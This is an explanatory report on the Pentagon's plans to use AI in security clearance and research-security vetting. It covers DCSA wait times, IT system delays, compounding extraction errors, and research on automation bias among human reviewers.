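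When the reporter asked about hiring, a Pentagon official pointed to a January directive on software, according to the fuller version of the article in C4ISRNET (2026). The directive required the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to identify "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities" and to create a common database of research grants. The press release from the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Pentagon), *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, adds "where practicable" to the plan for automation and lists more spot checks and more training for security staff.

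The Pentagon had ordered its staff to find or build a tool, and may not have had one yet. DCSA isn't in charge of the project. But assessing a professor's link to a Chinese laboratory is similar to assessing what a Luxembourg fund can do to Tern Systems, the fictional drone software firm, so the same mistakes could occur in both.

Software would not fix everything the inspector general found. About 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions in the sample lacked documents that can reveal a problematic relationship. A program could flag the missing documents, but someone would still have to get them.

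The rules also require judgment. Officials can't refuse a professor money just for writing a paper with a scientist in China. They have to apply a set of risk factors, which the Pentagon updated in March, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that investigators had made mistakes in the past by relying on proxies such as co-authorship, affiliation or nationality. They took a shared byline as proof that two scientists had worked together directly or shared data, and mistook old ties for current ones.

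In an invented example, a professor in Ohio finishes an experiment in 2021 with a colleague at a German university. The colleague then takes a job in Wuhan, and the paper comes out in 2024 with the Wuhan address. A publication database links the professor to Wuhan in 2024. Every entry is correct, but the professor has never worked with anyone in China.

University representatives, who spoke anonymously, gave two examples from a September 2025 report by the Republican-led House Select Committee on China. The committee had used AI tools in preparing the report, which alleged that the Pentagon had subsidized 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. The report named a state-backed Wuhan laboratory as sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also listed a paper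 on transistors by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, but the paper only cited work that the US military had funded.

The committee declined to comment on the two cases. Two mistakes among 1,400 papers don't establish an error rate, and it isn't clear whether software or a staff member made them. A good current model could probably have avoided both by reading the papers' funding statements. The committee's broader concern doesn't depend on these two cases. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, said in a press release (House Select Committee on China, *ICYMI*, 2026) that American research money must not contribute to the rise of China's military. But the January directive also ordered a year-long "damage assessment" that includes cases the committee had flagged, so a mistake in the committee's list could put a scientist under investigation.

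### The comparison with the China Initiative

Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, a first Trump administration program that prosecuted suspected economic spying and research theft for China. Prosecutors charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent with fraud, then later dropped many of the charges. C4ISRNET reported that about 30 percent of the program's 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding that often did not exist or did not have to be disclosed. Smith argued that AI trained on publication and affiliation records "can inherit the same flawed assumptions."

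The comparison has limits. The China Initiative brought criminal charges, while the Pentagon's screening is about who gets research money. Some of the hidden ties were also real. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. And people rather than software made the mistakes, as Smith himself pointed out. That weakens the usual remedy of having a person make the final decision, because a reviewer who shares the software's assumptions will probably approve its errors.

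Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, said the Pentagon had not explained what data the new tools would collect or consulted the affected researchers, which added to fears of ethnic profiling. The Pentagon replied that it does not normally disclose its criteria for assessing threats, whether people or machines apply them. Keeping the criteria secret makes it harder for a spy to avoid detection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a Chinese surname or birthplace affects the result. GAO recommended that five research agencies, including the Pentagon, assess whether their safeguards reasonably ensure nondiscrimination. NASA and the National Institutes of Health agreed, the Energy Department objected that it had designed its process to be fair, and the Pentagon did not comment.

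The Pentagon has since put more pressure on universities. In July it published an updated list of 130 foreign institutions, most of them Chinese, that it said raised the risk of research being misappropriated. In August it ordered 30 American institutions to review what it called "active institutional ties" with foreign entities of concern. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, as Fortune (2026) reported. It is unclear whether automated screening was used to choose the 30 institutions.

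### What former insiders would leave to people

Jeffrey Stoff has the opposite fear from the universities, that software will miss people who are hiding something. Stoff, a Chinese-language linguist who spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst, resigned in 2021 out of frustration with research security. He told C4ISRNET that AI should do "unsophisticated, labor-intensive tasks," such as comparing the organizations on a disclosure form with a blacklist. But he thinks people must inspect the results, because not every harmful tie leaves a trace that a machine can read. He also wants the Pentagon to hire more people who know the language and culture.

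David Cattler, who directed DCSA until September 2025 and now runs a consultancy, is more optimistic about AI. He called automated vetting tools "extremely useful" for searching large datasets and finding patterns of concern. He said automation can direct analysts to what matters when there are so many researchers to check and so many duplicate alerts. He also noted that people can deceive a human interviewer as easily as a computer, and he considers human and automated review much stronger together. But he described the tools as "decision support" for human analysts, whose job is to "assess context and intent."

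Cattler, like Nehmer, would leave the last step to a person, but they could still differ over which small decisions to give the software. One seemingly small factual question is whether a partnership is still active, and in the Ohio example the answer depends on context. If the software wrongly records the Wuhan link as an established fact, the analyst will judge the professor's intentions on a false basis.

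Document review in company vetting is somewhat less prone to this problem. A share register usually records who owned what on a given date, and owning a fifth of a company has a legal meaning, unlike sharing a byline. But registers can be out of date, and even a current entry doesn't establish how much influence an investor has in practice.

### Judging honesty from bodies and speech

Other critics, including national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors, object to software that would estimate whether a person is being truthful. They warned that scanning speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific support and would compound errors. They also thought it might violate civil liberties in a field where people have few of them. Sternstein took these concerns to DCSA before the October article on AI and the polygraph.

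The Pentagon has pursued this idea in several forms. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* describes a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, which wanted contactless sensors to measure signals such as breathing, heart rate and pupil size. Software would score the results in place of a human examiner. In May 2024, DCSA asked universities about a system that would combine bodily measurements with analysis of a person's language and use both to direct the interview. It planned to have experts explore using large language models for this.

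Research on eye movements reached trials outside the laboratory. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* follows the project through budget documents. The project began with EyeDetect, a commercial product that films a person's eyes while they answer questions on a screen and produces a "credibility score." By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing the method, with mixed results. DCSA's center for credibility research then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build a government-owned algorithm for it, and Congress added $3 million to the program for fiscal 2023. DCSA said it had been evaluating such systems because Congress required it to.

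The scientific objection is older than the current technology. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a major review of the evidence, covered the polygraph and possible alternatives, including close observation of voice, facial expression and choice of words. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who led the review, said there was no evidence of a bodily response that unambiguously means someone is lying. A pounding heart can also come from fear of being disbelieved. Fienberg said in Nextgov's *DOE reduces use of polygraph technology* (2006) that computer scoring would remove the examiner's subjective judgment, but "the computer isn't fixing the physiology."

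Facial expressions are also hard to interpret. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, described a review in which experts who had started with very different expectations examined more than 1,000 papers. They agreed that there was no scientific support for the assumption that facial movements readily reveal a person's emotions. Detecting deception is harder still, because software that correctly identified fear would also have to work out what the person was afraid of.

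Supporters could reply that much of this evidence is about 20 years old and that today's AI finds patterns no examiner could. A guest interviewed in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) agreed that the polygraph measures physiology, not truth, but expected AI to produce a better tool. That is possible, but the software would need a reliable signal to detect, as well as examples of people known to be lying about something serious. Volunteers who lie in a laboratory at a researcher's request may not behave like spies protecting secrets.

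In a September 30 statement, DCSA ruled out language models and the analysis of voices and faces in its current polygraph research, but the parts that Sternstein reported don't mention eye movements. In June, a week before Nehmer's panel, DCSA (2026) had asked suppliers about eye trackers and equipment to measure skin response, brain activity and heart rate for its Human Factors Research Lab. Some research on bodily signals therefore seems to be continuing, although laboratory research is far from use in clearance decisions. The fiscal 2026 budget documents listed no new money for the eye-movement project, and the current clearance directives don't authorize its scores as evidence.

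These objections don't apply to software that compares documents. Suppose Ruth Alder, the hypothetical engineer, writes on her questionnaire that she left a job in 2019, but her old employer's records list 2021. Software can report the mismatch without any theory of how liars behave, and an investigator can then ask her about it, since she may have mistyped the year.

### Contractors and unresolved alerts

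Contractors' complaints concern a system already in use. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government-industry advisory committee on September 2, 2026, that unresolved continuous vetting alerts had kept some employees from moving into new positions or programs. ClearanceJobs reported that these employees may still be working in trusted jobs, but an open alert can halt a move to another contract. For example, if the system mistakenly matched a cleared employee to another person's arrest, she might keep working on her current radar project but be unable to join the next one.

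Industry representatives wanted to know what kinds of alerts DCSA receives and how long it takes to resolve them. They had no agreed time limit to hold the agency to. Coleman asked for expected processing times and wanted DCSA to involve a company's facility security officer, the employee in charge of its security, in resolving alerts. That officer knows whether the person named in an alert still works there and usually has a current phone number. But employers would also hear about more alerts that turn out to be nothing.

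Tom Giancoli, DCSA's branch chief for personnel security, said the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts. He also said it had trouble contacting some of the people involved, who may have changed employers or left their trusted positions. That explains some of the delay, but not the delay for people still in the same jobs. The workload is large, with contractors' employees alone making up about a quarter of those enrolled, or 948,000 people according to Jamison and 984,000 according to ClearanceJobs.

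The contractors were asking for better handling of alerts, and the system has clear benefits. Agencies told GAO that access to real-time information about their personnel was the main benefit of the wider vetting reform. Biometric Update reported that in 2024 DCSA's Mark Livingston said continuous vetting turned up possible problems seven years and one month sooner than the old reinvestigations had for Secret clearance holders, and two years and seven months sooner for Top Secret holders. Those figures measure how early DCSA learns of a possible problem, while the contractors were asking how long it then takes to settle it.

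The Department of Homeland Security gave the same committee the kind of figures contractors want from DCSA. Jamison reported that the department had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days, and had rated 92 percent of them low risk and 2 percent high risk. With so many low-risk alerts, software that sorted alerts reliably could save reviewers a great deal of time. But even with a 13-day average, some cases could stay open for months, and those are the most likely to make an employee lose a new position.

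## How much of the wait AI could remove

When software speeds up one step of a process, the whole process normally gets shorter by the time saved in that step:

new total = old total − time saved in the automated step

Cutting "parts of" vetting from months to hours could therefore shorten the wait a lot or very little, depending on how much of it those parts take up now. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another. If two steps run at the same time, speeding up the shorter one doesn't shorten the wait. DCSA might trace the owners of Tern Systems, the invented drone software firm, in an afternoon, but if the investigation of Tern's chief executive takes another three months, Tern still waits three months. Software can also save more time than the formula gives if it frees staff to start queued cases sooner.

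### How long people wait

Ruth Alder, the hypothetical engineer, needs a Top Secret clearance, which puts her in the high-risk tier. First-time investigations in that tier took an average of 82 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April through June), according to the Performance Accountability Council. In the moderate-risk tier, which includes Secret clearances, they took an average of 57 days.

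A quarter earlier, the council would have reported 67 days for Ruth's tier, because the government then averaged only the fastest 90 percent of cases, a method Congress established in 2004. The council now counts every case, which makes the reported times longer but more accurate. If the fastest 90 percent averaged 67 days and all cases together averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months. Those applicants have the most to gain from a faster process, but they may be the hardest to help with software, because cases probably run long when a record is missing, a witness is hard to reach or a foreign contact needs explaining.

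The method also affects whether the government seems to be on time. The goal for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases was 80 days, and an average of 67 days is well under that. The goal for all cases is 45 days, and 82 days is nearly double that.

Both averages cover only the investigation. From July through September 2025, high-risk cases took 12 days to start, 168 to investigate and 40 to adjudicate, or 220 in all, according to the Performance Accountability Council. If software had made every adjudication instant, people would still have waited 180 days. The total had fallen to 148 days by early 2026, and the council projected 146 for the spring, against a goal of 75. All these numbers are rough, since GAO found in December 2025 that 86 percent of the timeliness data it reviewed from agencies was inaccurate and a third was off by more than 20 percent.

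About 80 percent of new workers can start before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR (Legacy Metrics)*. They start on a preliminary determination, which took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 days for moderate-risk ones in the spring of 2026. A faster final decision would not change when they start, though it could affect what they are allowed to see. Waiting is still a problem for some agencies. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) describes the delay at the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which was trying to rebuild its staff after cuts.

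The number of open investigations is also rising again. DCSA had about 121,000 in the spring quarter, up from 101,000 in the winter. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, a companion set of figures, gives a steeper rise, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. The two counts may cover different kinds of cases. Continuous vetting accounts for part of the increase, because open investigations into its alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The military and other agencies also sent more requests. AI that found more possible problems without helping to resolve them would make this queue longer.

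The council warned that the growing caseload could slow investigations in the following quarters. No report for July through September appears to have come out by early December, so it isn't clear whether that has happened.

### What has already shortened the wait for people

Investigations were getting much faster before Nehmer spoke. By the old method, the average for high-risk cases fell 57 percent, from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. The council attributed the early part of that decline to DCSA's efforts to cut waste and reduce its backlog, and did not credit AI.

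A case enters the average only when it closes, so an agency looks slower while it finishes a batch of old cases. DCSA was working through its backlog when the total was 220 days, and part of the later drop to 148 days probably reflects having fewer old cases left to close.

The end of periodic reinvestigations helped too, though it can't explain most of the change. Agencies requested 7,716 of them in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring of 2026, so investigators had more time for new applicants. If requests had stayed at the early 2025 level, DCSA would have received about 26,000 more over the following year, far fewer than the roughly 114,000 by which open cases fell in that time.

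Video interviews save investigators travel, but they probably had little to do with the drop. *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security* (Overbaugh, 2026) listed them in February among the improvements DCSA still had to make. If the agency introduces video interviews and AI at the same time, a before-and-after comparison won't separate their effects. DCSA would have to compare similar cases handled with and without the AI.

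The clearest published saving from automation comes from eVetting, which applies written rules to simple cases. According to the council, it produced more than 102,000 favorable adjudications across 34 agencies in 2025 and saved an estimated 4.2 million days. That is about 41 days per case, roughly the average time for adjudication. Automation can evidently remove nearly all of the adjudication time, and eVetting does so without AI. But it does not shorten the investigation, which takes longer.

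Other fixes would save very little time on average. When DCSA rejects an application, sorting it out takes an average of 12.5 days. Software that caught every mistake in advance would spare those applicants that delay, but DCSA rejects only 2.9 percent of applications, so the average wait across all applicants would fall by about nine hours.

### Where a company's time goes

Companies wait much longer, and their delays have different causes. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the government, studied those delays under a Pentagon contract. Its *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) found that companies waited an average of 40 weeks between submitting the SF 328, the form on foreign interests, and getting final approval. In the summary, MITRE wrote that reviewing and mitigating foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) commonly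 takes 40 weeks or more.

The 40-week figure is a useful estimate from a small group, but it is not an official average. MITRE collected data from 105 organizations. It counted 6,734 companies in the study because some of those organizations were associations and service firms that represent thousands of other companies. But its information on foreign ownership came from 21 companies and individuals, including 11 companies already under mitigation. MITRE also chose to focus on industry's experience and interviewed few officials, so the study may overrepresent companies with complaints.

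The wait starts before DCSA receives anything. Filling in the latest version of the SF 328 takes between 3 and 300 hours of work. The average is 138 hours, or about three and a half weeks for one person, yet MITRE found that companies typically need many months to a year to prepare the form. Much of that time presumably goes to waiting for answers from investors, subsidiaries and lawyers. Faster software at DCSA would not speed up those answers, such as the ones Tern needed from a Luxembourg fund.

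Once the papers arrive, mistakes cause the next delay. Officials told MITRE that more than half of companies' first clearance packages contain errors or omissions. Companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA points out problems a few at a time, so they fix one set only to be told of another. If a company's second attempt at the SF 328 is also deficient, DCSA sends it to the back of the line. Three people said they heard nothing from DCSA for a year after submitting the form, and then received a request for more information.

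Changes at the company can add to the delay. When a cleared company reports a new director or investor through NISS, DCSA's current system, it can't report anything else until DCSA approves that change, which can take from a few days to more than a year. Some companies wait until they can report several changes together, so DCSA may learn late about the foreign investor it most needs to know about.

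Finally, even after the two sides agree on mitigation, they can still wait for a signature. MITRE heard of waits ranging from several months to more than two years. One company spent 19 months getting DCSA to approve an updated agreement with mostly administrative changes. A company can often start work under temporary restrictions, but these tend to be stricter than the final ones. One firm could not deal with its foreign parent to obtain commercial technology, which delayed the work by more than a year. For a newcomer with foreign owners, the whole process can take up to three years.

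AI could shorten some of these delays more than others. Software could check a package on the day it arrives and list every missing document at once, which might remove several rounds of correspondence. It could also trace ownership faster. But a finished agreement would still have to wait for an official to sign it. MITRE recommended that DCSA let regional managers approve routine changes, let companies' security committees make more low-risk decisions themselves, and train its own staff in how venture capital works, none of which requires AI.

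### What 30 percent would save

Suppose Tern's case takes 280 days and document analysis accounts for 30 percent of it, or 84 days. The 30 percent is an assumption, because neither DCSA nor MITRE appears to have published the real share. If AI does the analysis in a few hours, Nehmer's claim would be true of that step, but Tern would still wait about 196 days, or more than six months.

If document analysis took up 60 percent of the time, 112 days would remain. Even at 90 percent, Tern would wait another 28 days.

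Catching errors early could save about as much. Suppose 100 of the 196 remaining days went to rounds of corrections, and a complete list of errors on the first day cut those to 20. The total would fall to 116 days. The 100 and 20 days are also assumed, but MITRE's interviews suggest that corrections are a large part of the wait. Checking a form for missing answers is also easier than judging how much power a foreign investor has.

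With its new company system, DCSA aims to finish 90 percent of facility clearance and FOCI cases within 14 days of receiving the package, and the rest within 30. Going from 280 days to 14 would remove 95 percent of the wait, compared with 30 percent in Tern's example.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because MITRE's 40 weeks runs to final approval, while DCSA's 14-day target excludes mitigation, which has a separate target averaging 45 days. A company that needed mitigation might wait about 59 days in total, still nearly 80 percent less than 40 weeks. DCSA's plan also doesn't define when a package counts as received. If DCSA starts counting only when the package is complete, the time spent on corrections is left out, and the agency could meet its target while companies wait much longer than 14 days.

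A large reduction is possible. DCSA has reported a five- to sixfold speedup for selected startups, which it credited mainly to reorganizing the work. It did not say how long the process took before the speedup. The same speedup would cut 280 days to between 47 and 56.

### Whether the systems will be ready

DCSA also needs working computer systems to run any new tools at scale, and it has a poor record of building them. NBIS, the personnel system, has the worse record. The Pentagon began developing it in 2016, after breaches at OPM had exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people, and planned to finish in 2019 but missed that date. DCSA took over in 2020 and aimed to deliver the initial capabilities by the end of fiscal 2023 and shut down the old systems a year later. It missed both dates and paused the program in early 2024.

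By the end of that fiscal year, the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion building NBIS and keeping the old systems running, Czyz told Congress. It now expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. Under the revised plan, it is moving data to the cloud and modernizing the old systems' code instead of building everything from scratch. It aims to finish development by September 2027 and retire the old equipment the following fiscal year.

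In its latest audit, GAO judged the program's cost estimate reliable, after finding the previous one unreliable in 2023. But it still considered the schedule unreliable, partly because managers had not identified a critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay pushes back the finish. They also had not estimated how likely various risks were to cause delays. In January 2026, the government updated its list of milestones related to NBIS, and at least 46 percent had slipped since the previous April.

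Program officials replied that they use Agile, a way of developing software in short cycles with frequent changes, and that defining a critical path would misrepresent and constrain their work. They also said they regularly discuss how short-term work affects cost and schedule. A detailed long-range schedule can quickly go out of date on an Agile project. But the program has promised a finish date, and in April 2025 it had committed to meeting all of GAO's scheduling standards. Without a critical path, managers can't easily tell which late tasks could delay the finish date.

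The Pentagon's political leadership was more willing to accept criticism. Overbaugh told the same House hearing that previous leaders' accounts of the agency's progress had been "too rosy" and that the recent gains on NBIS were "fragile." He promised to deliver the system by fiscal 2028 and described using smaller, competitive contracts instead of relying on one large contractor. DCSA had also moved seven NBIS systems into a single cloud environment. These are real improvements, but later milestones were still slipping. DCSA had aimed to close gaps in the main repository of vetting records by May 2026, but by the time of the council's spring report it expected to do so by September.

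AI that helps with individual tasks could arrive before NBIS is complete, and some automation, such as eVetting, already works with the old systems. But the agency keeps its records in many places, which makes such tools hard to spread across it. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed for a 2025 report said NBIS delays had disrupted their use of continuous vetting.

For companies, the corresponding system is NI2, which DCSA began developing in April 2024 and expects to cost about $163 million. It has three parts. The first assesses foreign ownership risks to Pentagon contracts, and DCSA expected it to start running in early 2026. The second updates a system that records the security requirements of classified contracts. The third replaces the core of NISS, including the handling of facility clearances.

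DCSA's dates for the third part, on which the 14-day target depends heavily, don't agree. Officials told GAO that it would arrive in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The June plan, published two months after GAO's report, keeps the earlier deadline of September 2027 for the whole system. DCSA may have sped up the work, but as of January 2026 it had not started developing that part.

GAO also found that DCSA had written the requirements for NI2 without collecting input from users, although its agreement for the project called for that input. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to consult users throughout development but gave no details of how it would do so, as it had for the audit's other three recommendations. DCSA officials said they were in the early stages of consulting users on the remaining two parts.

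Users described NISS as slow and often unavailable. They said it had no "back" button and made them enter the same data more than once. Fixing those problems could save time on every case without any AI. In 11 of GAO's 12 focus groups, though, regional staff said they would generally choose more colleagues over a better computer system. They were talking about reducing security risks, mostly through inspections, and not about clearance times, but many of the delays MITRE described also come from a shortage of people to answer, review and sign.

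DCSA could start using AI on company cases without waiting for NI2. Companies fill in the SF 328 outside NISS and upload it, so MITRE concluded that the agency could build an automatic error check for the form now. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is paying two companies to develop TurboFCL, a tool modeled on tax preparation software. It would guide applicants through the clearance paperwork and flag mistakes. The first prototypes were due in December 2025, with pilot tests to follow in 2026. MITRE recommended comparing applications prepared with the tool to those prepared by hand, including how long each took and how many errors remained. No results appear to be public yet.

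## Whether the AI's small decisions are right and reviewers catch its errors

Preparing an evidence package in hours helps DCSA only if the package is right or the analyst who reads it catches its errors. Software that is very accurate on each small decision can still produce many faulty packages, because each package contains so many decisions.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the software makes 40 small decisions about Tern Systems, the invented drone software firm, such as which of two people named Lindqvist represents its Luxembourg investor. Suppose also that each decision has a 98.3 percent chance of being right, the accuracy Driskell reported for the Michigan Tech students' prototype at extracting and classifying information. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.983 multiplied by itself 40 times:

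0.983⁴⁰ ≈ 0.50

About half of all packages would therefore contain at least one error. If DCSA prepared 43,000 packages a year, more than 21,000 would be flawed.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the figure of 40 decisions per package is a guess. With 10 decisions, 16 percent of packages would contain an error, and with 100, 82 percent would. If the tool got 99.9 percent of decisions right, only 4 percent of 40-decision packages would contain an error. Newer software may well reach that level when it copies text from clear documents, but choosing the right Lindqvist is harder.

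The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. But a badly scanned shareholder agreement could cause ten mistakes at once. Fewer packages would then contain errors, but each faulty package would contain more of them. Clustering could also be unfair, because if the software often confused names from one language, companies whose investors have such names would get most of the errors.

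Many errors would be harmless, such as a misspelled street name, but others would affect later entries. If the software picks the wrong Lindqvist, every later entry can be accurate but describe someone other than Tern.

### Missed risks and false alarms

The software may also help to identify companies that need a closer look. A single accuracy figure can be misleading, because most companies are probably safe. Suppose that 4,300 of the 43,000 companies carry real risk, and that a tool correctly classifies 95 percent of the risky ones and 95 percent of the safe ones. The 4,300 is only an illustration. DCSA expected its counterintelligence office to review that many companies with foreign ties each year, and many of those would turn out to be harmless.

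| | Tool flags the company | Tool does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky (4,300) | 4,085 | 215 missed |
| Safe (38,700) | 1,935 false alarms | 36,765 |

The tool misses 215 risky companies and flags 1,935 safe ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If only 430 companies were risky, the same tool would miss about 22 of them, and roughly five out of six flags would be wrong.

A false alarm wastes an analyst's time and could delay a contract, but the analyst can check it. If the software wrongly lists a foreign government as a part-owner of the Luxembourg fund, the analyst can open the register and see that the entry belongs to a different fund.

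A missed risk is harder to catch because the package contains nothing suspicious. In this example, only one in every 172 unflagged companies is risky, and few people would stay alert through that many clean files. Even an alert analyst might not find the problem, because the evidence may be in a document the software never retrieved. To find that document, the analyst would have to repeat the search the software was meant to do for them.

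DCSA could reduce misses by having the tool flag companies on weaker evidence. Suppose it then caught 99 percent of risky companies but wrongly flagged 15 percent of safe ones. Misses would fall from 215 to 43, while false alarms would triple to 5,805. The extra false alarms might be worth accepting for firms that make missile parts but not for firms that mow the grass at military bases.

### What the published tests measure

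DCSA does not appear to have released any accuracy test of the AI that Nehmer described. The student prototype's scores measure extraction, and a model that extracts well may still judge poorly. For example, it might find the clause that entitles the Luxembourg fund to "technical reports" but misjudge whether that includes source code. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97 percent accurate at extracting formal details such as dates and parties, but the models averaged below 40 percent on the substance of the legal analysis. Today's models are much stronger, so the low score is out of date, but the evidence package still needs separate tests of extraction and judgment.

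A more useful test would run the software on old cases whose outcomes DCSA already knows, without giving it the outcomes. The sample would need plenty of companies that turned out to be risky, because if 99 percent of the test cases were safe, a tool that never flagged a company would be 99 percent accurate.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Nehmer's answer to these concerns is that a senior analyst sees the package before anything happens. The protection this gives depends on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the software's design and how accountable the user is.

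*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when Tern's analyst accepts the wrong Lindqvist. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't point it out. To catch the 215 missed companies, the analyst would have to avoid errors of omission, which researchers have studied less.

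The experiment closest to DCSA's document work involved company reports. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that participants believed an AI had extracted, and they judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted mistakes modeled on those that language models make.

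Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which the figure had a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of the errors when they had to apply the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

These results support human review for simple mistakes. If an analyst checked all 40 items in Tern's package and caught 80 percent of the errors, the share of packages with an error would fall from about half to 13 percent. At a catch rate of 31 percent, it would fall only to 38 percent. Mistakes about what a fact means, which worry critics of automated vetting most, would get past the analyst much more often than mistakes in copying it.

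The participants were online workers who spent about a minute on each table, so trained analysts should do better. The experiment measured how many errors people caught, but it had no group working without AI suggestions, so it couldn't measure how many errors people missed because they trusted the AI.

In a study of radiologists, even experienced readers often failed to catch wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced.

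Seniority therefore helped, but even very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. The setup was artificial because it used a simulated product and gave far more bad advice than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the readers were professionals doing a task from their own field, as DCSA's analysts would be.

Other evidence on experts is more encouraging. Of 13 studies covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the others paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers had no stake in the answer and so little reason to check it.

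National security training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

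In the easier rounds with AI advice, including many where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's followed it, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that its testing was unfinished.

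The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That number probably exaggerates their distrust, because the trial counts are about what the design would produce if they included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the person was already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They also didn't test errors of omission, so the experiment can't show whether the cadets would notice a hostile aircraft that the software failed to mention.

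Good advice can also improve decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made correct decisions much more likely, but wrong support made people less accurate than people working without it. The benefit of a package therefore depends on how often the software is right as well as on the reviewer.

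Making the software more accurate can weaken the review. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct packages in a row has good reason to trust the next one. More accurate software will usually still mean fewer mistakes overall, but DCSA can't assume analysts will catch the same share of those that remain.

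### What could make the review stronger

One remedy is for the analyst to form a view before seeing the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced overreliance. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the software's view, so the experiment can't establish how much that order helped.

Applying the remedy to every item would use up much of the time the AI saves, but DCSA could limit it to the decisions that matter most. In Tern's case, the software could display both Lindqvists with their addresses and directorships and let the analyst choose one before showing its own choice. For the overall result, the analyst could read the evidence and write a provisional risk finding before opening the software's conclusion. Any disagreement between the analyst and the software would then be on record.

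Adding an explanation is easier but less reliable. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching with or without an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than those who worked without one, whether the AI gave only a label, added written reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. With labels alone, the tutors were wrong in 66 percent of these cases and the public in about 76 percent.

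According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when they make the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A link to the exact line of the Luxembourg register would do that, but with a fluent paragraph on why the fund seems low-risk, the analyst would still have to find out whether it was true.

The analyst also needs enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumor cells in tissue samples was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 right answers. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right answers more often, but when they did, it seemed to make their estimates less accurate.

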